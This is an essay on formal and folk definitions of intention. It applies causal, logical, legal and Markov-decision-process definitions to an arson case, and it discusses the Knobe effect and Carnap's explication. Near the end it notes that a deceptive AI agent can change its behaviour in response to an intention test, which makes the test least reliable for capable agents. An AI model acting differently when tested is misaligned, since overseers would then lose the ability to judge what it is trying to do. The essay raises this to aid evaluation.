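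Ward and colleagues object that the best possible value may be one the agent cannot influence. Their example is a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, but the problem also arises for Bob. Suppose that on one night in ten a computer error will make the insurer pay him 150 whatever he does. After a fire, he could receive either 100 or 150. Because 150 is better, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he intends to bring about the mistaken payment, which his fire does not affect, and does not intend the ordinary payment of 100, which is why he started the fire. Ward and colleagues' definition more sensibly implies the opposite.

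Both definitions compare the action with a reference set of alternatives, and the choice of set can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, worth 3. The effort of working subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7 overall. Another job with the same pay and effort would have pleased his parents instead, worth 2. If the only alternative in the set is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, since not working would be at least as good only if it also brought him both (5 + 3 = 8). If the only alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

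Choosing the reference set sometimes involves a moral judgment. In one example, an agent can either save George or save both Tom and Jim, which would ruin a pair of new shoes. The agent saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe as the "moral" action, the agent also intends to keep the shoes clean. They give good reasons for leaving the choice of reference set open, but as a result, two observers who know all the agent's beliefs and desires can still disagree about its intentions.

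The other inputs are the agent's utility function and the probabilities it gives to different causal models. An economist might estimate these from many choices, with the assumptions such estimates always need, but could not estimate them from one fire.

### Choice with commitment

Definitions based on a single decision explain little about how an intention guides an agent over time. The philosopher Michael Bratman described three things that intentions do, and Cohen and Levesque built a logical theory to account for them in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). First, an intention gives the agent a problem to solve. Once Bob intends to collect the insurance, he has to work out how to start a fire that looks accidental. Second, it rules out conflicting intentions. Reading notes on the paper give the example of a cook with only one egg, who can't rationally intend both to boil it and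 to make an omelette with it. Similarly, Bob can't plan to rent out the garage next week. Third, agents keep track of whether they have succeeded and try again if they haven't. If the insurer loses his claim form, Bob will send another.

Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a special kind of persistent goal. According to a summary of *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, an agent pursues such a goal until the goal is achieved or the agent knows it is impossible or finds it no longer relevant. *Intention is commitment with expectation*, a thesis on theories of this kind, contrasts this approach with logics that treat intention as a basic notion. In those logics, we can work out what follows if Bob intends the payment, but not what would make it true that he intends it.

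Alice's car plays none of the three roles. Bob does not look for ways to destroy it, and he won't try again if it survives. Whether he was committed to the payment depends on why he wanted it. When the insurer refuses to pay for the fire, Bob gives up, although a flood claim might still succeed. He hasn't achieved the goal, and it isn't impossible, so the only permitted reason for dropping it is that it is no longer relevant. That reason applies if he wanted the payment to make a profit, since a burst pipe would probably lose him money.

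An advantage of this theory is that it covers intentions that nobody has acted on yet. If Bob is planning the fire for next month, he already intends to collect the insurance, but the other definitions can't be applied yet because there has been no fire.

Applying the theory requires a record of the agent's beliefs, goals and plans over time. Some software stores its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and Cano Córdoba (2025) observes in *Towards Responsible AI* that anyone with access to such a program can read them. Agents produced by machine learning have no such record. In Bob's case, an investigator might find messages or a receipt for petrol, but would have to infer his plans from them.

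### Wanting, believing and failing

Antony Duff's legal definition is much shorter. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* quotes it, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Bob meets all three conditions for the payment, but only the second for the destruction of the car. Even if he had welcomed the destruction a little, he would not meet the third, because his belief that the fire would destroy the car was not his reason for starting it.

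The last condition is the hardest to apply. In the version where losing the car was worth 40 to Bob, he would have started the fire for either reason alone. Removing one belief can't show whether he acted because of it, since he would have gone ahead anyway. Under Duff's wording, we have to judge what moved him, while Ward and colleagues' second stage gives us a calculation.

Duff's other test is whether the agent would see her action as a failure without the effect. Bob expects the fire to be worth 80. Without the payment, it would be worth −20, and he would regard it as a failure. If the car survived, the fire would be worth 85, and he would be relieved.

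*Model-Free RL Agents* applies both tests to reinforcement learning agents that learn by trial and error, without a model of what their actions will do. Such an agent has a reward function, which might count as wanting, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that have led to reward. The paper concedes that calling this tendency a belief may be "stretching" the word. For agents that estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, it suggests a test of disappointment instead. If the estimate fell when an outcome failed to occur, we could say that the agent had been aiming at that outcome.

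But an agent can be disappointed without having failed. If the loss of the car were worth +10 to Bob, its survival would reduce the value of the fire from 95 to 85. He would be mildly disappointed but would still consider the fire a success. A test that counted any drop in value would treat the loss of the car as part of his aim, while Duff's test and Ward and colleagues' definition would not.

Duff's tests require knowing only what the agent wants, what she believes and what she would count as success. Courts routinely infer all three from conduct and testimony. The tests don't require an explicit causal model or a complete utility function. The paper argues that we should judge a learned agent's intent using the data or simulated environment it learned from. Its developers may have access to these, but an outsider usually does not.

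### Agents in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Cano Córdoba uses such models to define evidence of intention without mentioning beliefs or desires. In the strict version, an agent shows evidence of intending an outcome if no policy in a chosen comparison set would make that outcome more likely. The graded version uses the intention-quotient and the scope of agency (the gap between the best and worst policies), as in the delivery robot example.

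Bob's quotient for the payment is 1, because the fire makes the payment certain and no policy could do better. The scope of agency is also 1. Both figures are the same for the destruction of Alice's car, because the fire makes it certain and doing nothing would have prevented it. Under the definition, this one decision is the strongest possible evidence that Bob intended both outcomes.

Cano Córdoba's remedy is to examine more situations. The method averages the quotient over all the states examined, giving more weight to those where the agent had more influence, and allows a conclusion only if the average scope of agency is high enough. In a simulated example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. For the actual sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the evidence was insufficient. Adding 20 variations,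 such as a drier road or no truck, raised the averages to 0.84 and 0.50, which met the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for intentional behaviour. The car had in fact been programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could. In a comparison of three drivers, this one scored 0.86 and a cautious one 0.14. A reckless one that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53, and its result was still inconclusive after 100 sequences.

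We can do the same for Bob by supposing that Alice had parked down the street. If he would still burn his own garage, he does nothing to destroy her car, so his quotient for its destruction is 0. One such scene lowers the average to 0.5, and four lower it to 0.2, below the 0.25 that Cano Córdoba uses as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. This works only if we also add setting fire to the car itself to Bob's options, because otherwise he has no influence over the car in the new scenes and they get no weight. A human expert would also have to think of the scenes in which Bob's fire does not destroy the car, since Cano Córdoba's two automatic methods keep only sequences that still end in the harm.

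The same framework also defines commitment numerically. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This resembles a persistent goal, but it uses probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs about whether the outcome has been achieved or is impossible.

This method requires an accurate model of the environment, the agent's whole policy and a set of policies to compare it with. An outside observer could obtain more of these inputs than of those for most of the other definitions. A company could supply the first two for a self-driving car, though it might have to translate a neural network into a policy first. Because the method ignores beliefs, some mistakes look like intentions. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. It speeds up in slow zones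 just as a car that intended to break the limit there would, and the method can't distinguish the two.

### Verdicts on Bob's fire

For Bob as first described, who slightly regrets the damage to Alice's car, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Payment | Destruction of Alice's car | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional Agency Experiment | One round passed | One round passed | Causal model, list of actions, choices when an action would fail |
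| Ward and colleagues | Intended | Not intended | Bob's causal model, utility function and alternatives |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Intended | Not intended | Causal model, and choices when the outcome is guaranteed |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Intended | Not intended | Bob's causal models, utility function and alternatives |
| Cohen and Levesque | Intended, if his goal depended on making a profit | Not intended | Record of beliefs, goals and plans |
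| Duff, want-believe-act | Intended | Not intended | What he wanted and believed, and why he acted |
| Duff, failure test | Intended | Not intended | What he would have counted as failure |
| Cano Córdoba, this decision only | Evidence of intention (quotient 1) | Evidence of intention (quotient 1) | Model of the environment, Bob's policy and others to compare it with |

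## Where ordinary judgments of intention depart from the definitions

Most of the definitions applied to Bob's fire imply that he did not intend to destroy Alice's car. Experiments on similar cases suggest that many ordinary people would still say he destroyed it intentionally.

### The ordinary concept

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe gave people 20 short descriptions of behaviour and asked how intentional each was. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) reports an agreement of 0.99, which was no higher when the instructions defined "intentional". This suggests that people already share a concept of intentional behaviour.

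The figure shows that the group's average ratings are dependable, but individuals may still disagree a good deal. An agreement score of this kind rises with the number of raters. If the answers of any two people correlated at only 0.5, a group of 100 would still reach

(100 × 0.5) / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99

Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with samples of 46 and 817 people in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*. They again found high agreement, and a definition again made no difference to the ratings.

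When Malle and Knobe asked what it means to do something intentionally, people mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action leads to it, an intention to act, and awareness of acting. A further study found that skill also mattered. People said that a man had intentionally made a penny land on heads only if they had evidence that he could do this reliably. Without that evidence, they could still accept that he had intended it to land on heads.

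None of the formal definitions requires skill. A definition of aims doesn't need to, since anyone can aim for a coin to land heads. But acting intentionally, as people ordinarily judge it, does require skill, so a definition of aims can't also define acting intentionally.

The ordinary concept of intention is also closely tied to how people explain behaviour. Malle had one group of students judge how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explain them. The more intentional the first group judged a behaviour to be, the more likely the second group was to explain it by the agent's reasons rather than by mere causes (a correlation of 0.93). This fits Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason.

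### The chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment" (or "helping"), says he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and starts the programme. The environment then suffers or benefits, as predicted.

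Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had moved them out intentionally.

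The result has replicated well. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published experiments, including the chairman experiment, each in about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. FORRT's replication database entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gives the difference between the two stories as 1.75 standard deviations in the replication and 1.45 in the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional.

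One exception is *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh), which found no such asymmetry among 416 Iranian students. But each student read one of 16 newly written stories, leaving only 26 readers per story, so we can't tell whether the different result came from the population, the stories or chance.

Definitions that separate aims from side effects do not predict the asymmetry. Suppose the chairman values the profit at 100 and the state of the environment at 0. Ward and colleagues' test is whether scrapping the programme would be as good for him if its effect on the environment were guaranteed anyway. Scrapping it would be worth 0, compared with 100 for starting it, so he intends neither the harm nor the help. He indirectly intends the effect in both stories, because he expects it. Cano Córdoba's intention-quotient is 1 in both, because starting the programme makes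 the effect certain.

The two chairmen have the same beliefs, options and indifference, and the programme is equally certain to affect the environment in both cases. Any definition that uses only these facts fails in the same way, because it must judge both cases alike. It can give different verdicts only if it also considers whether the effect is good or bad, or if readers are attributing different attitudes to the two men. Readers might reason that going ahead despite a warning reveals how little the first chairman cares, while anyone would start a programme that helped. But both men say they don't care, so readers hardly need to infer it.

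### "Intentionally" and "intention"

Knobe then asked 63 people about the same stories, using two different questions. Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, gives the percentages who answered yes:

| Question | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chairman do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention to do it? | 29% | 0% |

The formal definitions match people's answers to the second question much better. Most people agreed with them that it was not the chairman's intention to harm the environment, though 29% disagreed, and everybody agreed that it was not his intention to help. Only about 16 people answered each question about each story, so the exact figures are uncertain. *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006) describes a similar division, in which people seem to apply "intention" according to what they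 think was in the agent's mind, but "intentionally" partly according to whether the behaviour was good or bad.

The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence against a definition of what an agent aims at, but strong evidence against using such a definition for the word "intentionally", as Ward and colleagues do when they define what an agent intentionally causes. People may also judge the paid workman, who keeps pumping after he learns of the poison, as they judge the chairman. If so, they will say that he poisons the household intentionally, agreeing with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rather than with Anscombe.

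### Whether blame distorts the answer

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, without really believing it, because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse.

Knobe tested this with a sentence that does not use the word "intentionally". A man who trips on his way to the refrigerator did not trip "in order to" get a beer, because he did not trip intentionally. So Knobe asked 77 people to rate how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 (sounds wrong) to +3 (sounds right), the average was +0.6 for harm and −1 for help. The difference supports Knobe's view, though +0.6 is only slightly above the midpoint.

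A more direct test is to let people condemn the chairman in some other way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021) asked people whether they agreed that he did not harm the environment intentionally, but harmed it knowingly and deserves blame. People agreed with this about as much as others agreed that he had not helped the environment intentionally, which seemed to confirm that blame drove the original answers.

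In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that people were agreeing with the second half of the statement. They point out that we can accept "Shaq isn't big, but huge" without thinking that he isn't big. In their first study, 67 people ranked four statements covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. Of these people, 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame, while 21% ranked first the statement that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally. In a second study with 250 people, the average participant again agreed that he had acted intentionally and deserved blame. However, agreement was only slightly higher than for the statement that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally, and the difference was significant only when the researchers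 combined two groups and used a one-tailed test.

People generally seem to mean what they say about the chairman, though these studies can't rule out that anger at him changes what they sincerely believe. Blame can't explain why people say that a customer who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink pays it intentionally, even though paying more is not the customer's goal. But the payment is arguably a means to the drink, and a definition of aims that includes means would count it as intended.

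### A rule about causes

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that ordinary judgments of intention follow a rule: an agent did something intentionally to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it in the usual way, through a decision. The attitude is typically a desire, but it can also be indifference or mild dislike.

On this account, people judge what caused an event by imagining how things might have gone, and normal alternatives come to mind most easily. We expect a chairman to care about the environment, so we imagine one who does. In the harm story, that chairman would reject the programme, and the environment would not be harmed. In the help story, he would still start the programme. The real chairman's indifference therefore affects whether the environment is harmed, but not whether it is helped.

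Quillien and German tested the rule by asking about causes and intentions separately. In one study, 195 people read 19 of Malle and Knobe's descriptions of a woman called Anne, whose behaviours ranged from sweating to stealing a pound of peaches. Half rated how intentional each behaviour was, and half rated how far it depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The average ratings correlated at 0.96. Almost any sensible theory would predict a high correlation across such varied examples, so the chairman case is a better test. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that his not caring caused the effect averaged 7.23 when the effect was harmful and 4.42 when it was helpful. Agreement that he acted intentionally averaged 7.26 for the harmful effect and 3.06 for the helpful one. But everyone answered the question about causes first, which may have influenced their answers about intention.

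Their most distinctive evidence comes from a committee of two that decides on a professor's request for computers. Mr A almost always votes Yes and Mr B almost always votes No, but today both vote Yes. Suppose that A normally votes Yes 90% of the time and B 10%, independently. If the request needs both votes, its success depends mainly on B, because A's vote is nearly always there. If one vote is enough, success depends mainly on A. We can measure this by the correlation between each man's vote and the result across the possible votes, and compare it with people's ratings (from 1 to 7) of whether he intentionally gave the professor the computers:

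| | Mr A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes needed: correlation | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Both votes needed: rating | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One vote enough: correlation | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| One vote enough: rating | 5.39 | 4.83 |

About 130 people gave these ratings. They judged the unusual vote more intentional when the request needed both votes and less intentional when it needed only one. Theories in which breaking a norm always makes an act seem more intentional don't predict this reversal. The effects are small, at about half a point each, while the simplified calculation suggests large ones.

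The rule also requires less belief than Malle and Knobe's list suggests. In an earlier experiment, a bowler thought he had little chance of knocking over what he believed were 200-pound metal pins. The pins were ordinary, and he knocked them all down. People overwhelmingly said he did it intentionally. Formal definitions that use the agent's own probabilities can also count him as aiming at the pins, because a small chance of success is enough to make trying worthwhile.

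Lucky successes are harder to explain with the rule. When a poor marksman's hand slipped and the bullet still hit the bull's-eye, only 28% of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% for an expert's perfect shot. But most people say that a poor marksman who kills his aunt with an equally lucky shot kills her intentionally. Quillien and German admit that current models of causal judgment don't predict this. The man's wicked desire should make his attitude seem more of a cause and his luck should make it seem less of one, but the models don't determine which effect is stronger.

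If the rule is broadly right, ordinary judgments of intentional action are orderly enough to define. But the definition requires information about which attitudes are normal or proper, which most of the formal definitions do not use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comes closest, since it allows a moral judgment to help select the alternatives. Quillien and German also warn that the concept would be very hard to teach to a machine that lacked people's other abilities, because the rule is short only for someone who can already reason about minds and causes.

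### The newspaper editor

If judgments of intention depend on so many factors, we can't easily infer any one of those factors from them. *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences* (Quillien, 2025) makes this point about an experiment by Will Gervais and colleagues. Participants read about an editor who publishes an article on religion to sell more newspapers. He knows that it will make more people believe in God but doesn't care. Participants did not think that he intended this effect. When the article instead reduced belief, they were slightly more likely to say that he intended the effect. Because people more readily call bad effects intentional, Gervais and colleagues concluded that people, even atheists, intuitively prefer religious belief.

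Quillien replies that the same inference would lead elsewhere to the absurd conclusion that people favour concentration camps or nuclear explosions. In one study, the head of a company in Nazi Germany refused to adopt a policy that would have made it easier to send people to concentration camps. People judged that he refused intentionally, but were less likely to say that a man who complied did so intentionally. In another study, someone guessed a ten-digit code by incredible luck. People said that he brought about the result intentionally when the code prevented a nuclear explosion, but not when it won him a lottery.

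Quillien accepts the asymmetry about the editor but denies that it reveals a preference. The same caution applies to using such surveys to test a formal definition, because people who say that an agent acted intentionally may be reporting its aim, or they may be reacting to how unusual its choice was or how much depended on it.

### The nervous climber

Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief cause what he wanted, but he never chooses to let go and does not do so intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from desire to outcome a deviant causal chain.

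The climber's case is a counterexample to any definition that counts an action as intentional whenever a suitable desire and belief cause it. Duff's definition, for instance, requires the agent to act because of her belief. If "because" means only that the belief was a cause, the climber meets this condition as well as the other two. Davidson added that the causation must happen in the right way, but he did not explain which ways are right.

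The climber is also a problem for Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose he knew that rescuers were about to take the weight off the rope. He would have no reason to dwell on letting go, so he would not become nervous and lose his grip. Because his behaviour would change, the test would wrongly count losing the weight as something he intended. Their main definition avoids this mistake only if whoever builds the model already knows that the slip was not a decision. We can use the definition to identify which outcomes a choice was for, but we have to establish separately that there was a choice.

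Quillien and German's rule excludes the climber because his desire worked through his nerves and bypassed any decision. They tested a calmer version of the idea with 263 people. Office workers have chips in their heads that control the air conditioning. In one version a worker makes a mental request for a cooler room, and in the other the chip simply detects that he would like one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

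| | His wanting it made the room cooler | He intentionally made it cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Worker makes a request | 5.22 | 5.26 |
| Chip detects the desire | 4.64 | 3.15 |

People mostly accepted that the desire had caused the cooling in the second version, but they were much less willing to call the cooling intentional. So they seem to treat a decision as part of acting intentionally, which is consistent with the rule.

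The definitions already handle some deviant causal chains. Quillien and German told 201 people about a woman who is driving to buy a gun to kill a man when she accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be him. Agreement that she killed him intentionally averaged 2.76 out of 7, compared with 6.78 in a version where she recognised him and accelerated. Ward and colleagues also conclude that Louis, who runs over his uncle in the same accidental way, does not kill him intentionally.

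### Two targets

Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game, the player tries to guide a missile into a target. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He tries for both anyway because that gives him a better chance of hitting one, and he hits the first through skill.

In Michael Bratman's video game example, a player tries to hit two targets at once, one with each hand, knowing that he can hit either but not both. He hits one of them, and surely does so intentionally. If this required having intended to hit it, he must have intended to hit the other target too, since he was trying for both in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. That would be irrational, but there is nothing irrational about how he played. Bratman concludes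 that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing.

Suppose the player wins a prize worth 100 for hitting either target. If he plays both games, he has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target, and if he concentrates on one, he has a 0.4 chance of hitting it. Playing both is therefore worth 60 on average, and playing one is worth 40. By the second version of Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends to hit the first target, because not playing would be worth 100 if that hit were guaranteed. The same holds for the second target, so the definition attributes two incompatible intentions to a sensible player.

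Whether this is a fault depends on what the definition is for. If an intention is an aim, the player can intend to hit each target, just as someone can apply for two jobs when she could accept only one. If an intention is a commitment that guides further planning, as it is for Cohen and Levesque, he can't rationally have both intentions. One reply is that he intends only to hit one target or the other. His intentions would then be consistent, but he would have no intention to hit the first target, which he hit intentionally. The case therefore shows that no single simple definition can cover aims, plans and intentional action.

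### Legal categories and cultural differences

The law in common-law countries has often left intent undefined and relied on jurors to share a concept of it, according to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. Malle and Nelson (2003) contrast people's consistent ordinary concept with a "bewildering variety" of related legal ones. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, is meant to be more exact. Under the Code, a person acts purposely if he consciously aims to cause the result, knowingly if he is practically certain of it, recklessly if he consciously disregards a serious risk of it, and negligently if he should have been aware of the risk. By these definitions, the chairman harms the environment knowingly but not purposely.

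Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether ordinary people can sort cases this way. Even without the Code's definitions, participants regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. They did not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct, which differ in how sure the agent was rather than in what the agent was aiming at. In a follow-up, *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (2017), Vilares, Wesley and colleagues used brain scans to predict with high accuracy which of these two states their participants were in. The distinction therefore seems to reflect a real difference, even though observers find it hard to apply.

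Cultures also differ in how much an agent's intention affects moral judgment. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues compared ten societies, eight of them small-scale. People in all ten considered intentions or mitigating circumstances, but to widely varying degrees. This doesn't show that they have different concepts of intention, since two villages could agree that a man took someone else's bag by accident and still disagree about whether that excuses him. But the variation is a further reason not to use blame as a substitute for judgments of intention.

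### Errors by people and faults in definitions

We can call a judgment an error if it conflicts with a standard the person was trying to apply. Jurors make such an error when they confuse knowledge with recklessness after hearing the Code's definitions. In the climber's case, the fault is in the definitions. He did not let go intentionally, because he never decided to, and a definition that counts his letting go as intentional fails to distinguish a cause from a reason. Leaving out skill is a fault only in a definition meant to cover acting intentionally.

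It is unresolved whether the majority judgments about the chairman are both correct. If "intentionally" describes only what is in an agent's mind, the majority must be wrong about one of the two stories, because the chairman's mind is the same in both. If Quillien and German are right, the word also describes how much the outcome depended on his attitude, and both majorities are applying it correctly. We can't tell from the ratings alone which standard people should use.

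People may not share one standard for judging intention. In the German survey, nearly one in ten respondents denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and the size of the asymmetry varied with gender, migration background and whether the person held a managerial job. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues infer that no single explanation is likely to fit everyone. If people's standards do differ, no single formal definition could match everyone's use of "intentionally."

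## Whether a definition must agree with intuition

If people use "intentionally" by different standards, any exact definition will conflict with somebody's intuition. In reply to gworley, Gietelink Oldenziel said that his post simply stipulates what it means to have a goal. A stipulation can be a bad choice even though it can't be false, and philosophers have thought about how to replace an everyday concept well.

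### Carnap's explication

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, "the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). The new concept should meet four requirements to a sufficient degree. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, have exact rules of use, help us state general laws or theorems (which Carnap called fruitfulness), and be simple.

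Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, discusses Carnap's example of replacing "warmer" with temperature. What feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers give exact rules for applying the concept of temperature, and the concept appears in the ideal gas law. Both the rules and the law are simple.

Felt and measured temperature sometimes differ. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although both are at the same temperature. We trust the thermometer because physics also explains why the railing feels colder. Metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

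An explication can even change the classification of a clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of whales, which people used to call fish until biologists found it more useful not to, even though the change went against intuition.

Carnap held that no explication is the correct one, and that we can't judge which of two explications is better from within either of them. So Gietelink Oldenziel is right that nobody can reject his conclusion within the model, but gworley can still object to adopting the model.

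### Testing a definition of intention

Carnap wanted people to clarify which use of a concept they meant before replacing it. Ward and colleagues do this by defining the intention with which an agent acts and distinguishing it from intentional action and from intentions for the future.

Their definition is fairly similar to the ordinary one. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter. She intends all three benefits but not the newsletter under the definition, and most of us would agree. They also check the definition against a list of requirements that another researcher, Ashton, proposed for algorithms, such as that an agent who intends an end also intends the means. But it gives strange results for Bob's payment on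 rainy nights, and we can't use it to determine whether the nervous climber made a decision.

The definition is exact once someone has supplied the causal model, the utilities and the alternatives, but choosing these inputs takes judgment. It also covers only a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy.

The main strength of Ward and colleagues' definition of intention is its fruitfulness. They connect intention with an existing concept, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive if it would matter to the agent to control an outcome separately from everything else its decision affects. They prove that the incentive requires the same path of arrows in a causal diagram as an intention does, and that wherever the path exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram makes the outcome intended. A usable definition of intention could also help define concepts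 that depend on it. Ward and colleagues cite researchers who left intent out of their definition of lying by language models because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models.

The first version of the definition fits in a sentence, but the final version is more complicated because it requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Just twenty yes-or-no outcomes form over a million sets (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Ward and colleagues admitted that checking every set was infeasible when they assessed the CoinRun agents.

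The definition in "The Intentional Agency Experiment" is simpler, but it fails in a clear case because it implies that the robot that was wrong about the lift did not want to deliver the parcel. If having a goal required always choosing the best action, AlphaGo would not have had the goal of winning at Go, because its successor AlphaZero plays better. Reclassifying whales as mammals helped biology, but the post offers no theorem or prediction that depends on denying that the robot had a goal.

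### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept, but only manages "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and neither of them seems to be mistaken, so we might conclude that the plate isn't really warm or cold. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning or why it was tempting.

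Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. Nobody, he argued, accuses a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher has pointed out that the analogy is weak because Strawson's problem was about ordinary language itself, while the bacteriologist's was never about the pocketknife.

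Gietelink Oldenziel's post raises both kinds of problem. The first is what intention is. That question is about our everyday concept, so a stipulated definition does change the subject. The second is how to discern what a malicious AI system is trying to do, and a specialised definition might be just what we need for that.

Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language. His work on confirmation supports this. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 confirms it in the sense of adding support, but not in the sense of making it likely to be true. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap showed that some of these principles are about added support and others are about high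 probability, so the paradox came from mixing the two.

The same approach may work for Bratman's video games. Separating aims from plans there also explains why the player's intentions seemed irrational, which is the kind of explanation Strawson wanted.

Pinder's answer to Strawson depends on whether the new concept replaces the old one or joins it. If we keep both, we haven't changed the subject, and we can use one to learn about the other. Maher suggests proving something about the exact concept, then checking whether it also holds for the ordinary one. For example, Ward and colleagues prove that agents can't intentionally cause what they believe they can't influence, and this seems true of ordinary intention too. A woman watching a match on television can hope that her team will win, but she can't intend it.

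This method works only where the concepts are similar, and experiments can test whether they are. Jonah Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the draws. On average, his formula for explanatory power came closer to their ratings than rival formulas did. Researchers could compare definitions of intention in the same way, by asking people about cases where the definitions give different results.

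### Galileo and air resistance

Gietelink Oldenziel compared his model to Galileo's law of falling bodies. The law leaves out air resistance, but we can calculate how much this matters. Under the law, any ball dropped from 20 metres lands after about 2.02 seconds. By a rough modern calculation, drag adds about 0.004 seconds for an iron ball 10 centimetres across and about 0.9 seconds for a table-tennis ball.

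This idealisation is safe because we know what it leaves out and when it fails, as it does for table-tennis balls. We can also estimate the error and remove it, either by including drag in the calculation or by pumping out the air.

The Intentional Agency Experiment leaves out false beliefs, limited thinking time, competing goals and deception. We can sometimes remove the first two by showing the mistaken robot that the lift works and by giving it longer to think. Competing goals are harder to remove, because a robot that still takes the ramp may be saving its battery, and we would have to think of that possibility before we could test for it.

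Deception does not meet the condition, because a deceptive agent changes its behavior in response to the test, whereas the drag on a ball is the same whether or not anyone is timing it. The resulting error may also be largest for the most capable agents, which motivated the post.

Another difference is that we can check Galileo's law with a clock. When gworley's intuition conflicts with the definition, the conflict may be over what we should measure, and more accurate measurements wouldn't settle that.

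Gietelink Oldenziel also told a story about a Jesuit scholar who refused to look through Galileo's telescope, objecting that there might be smudges on it. He later added a note that the story was almost certainly false, but his argument doesn't depend on the story. It is reasonable to doubt an untested instrument, but we can test a telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. In the same way, we can test a definition of intention on agents whose aims we already know.

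### Using human judgment and overruling it

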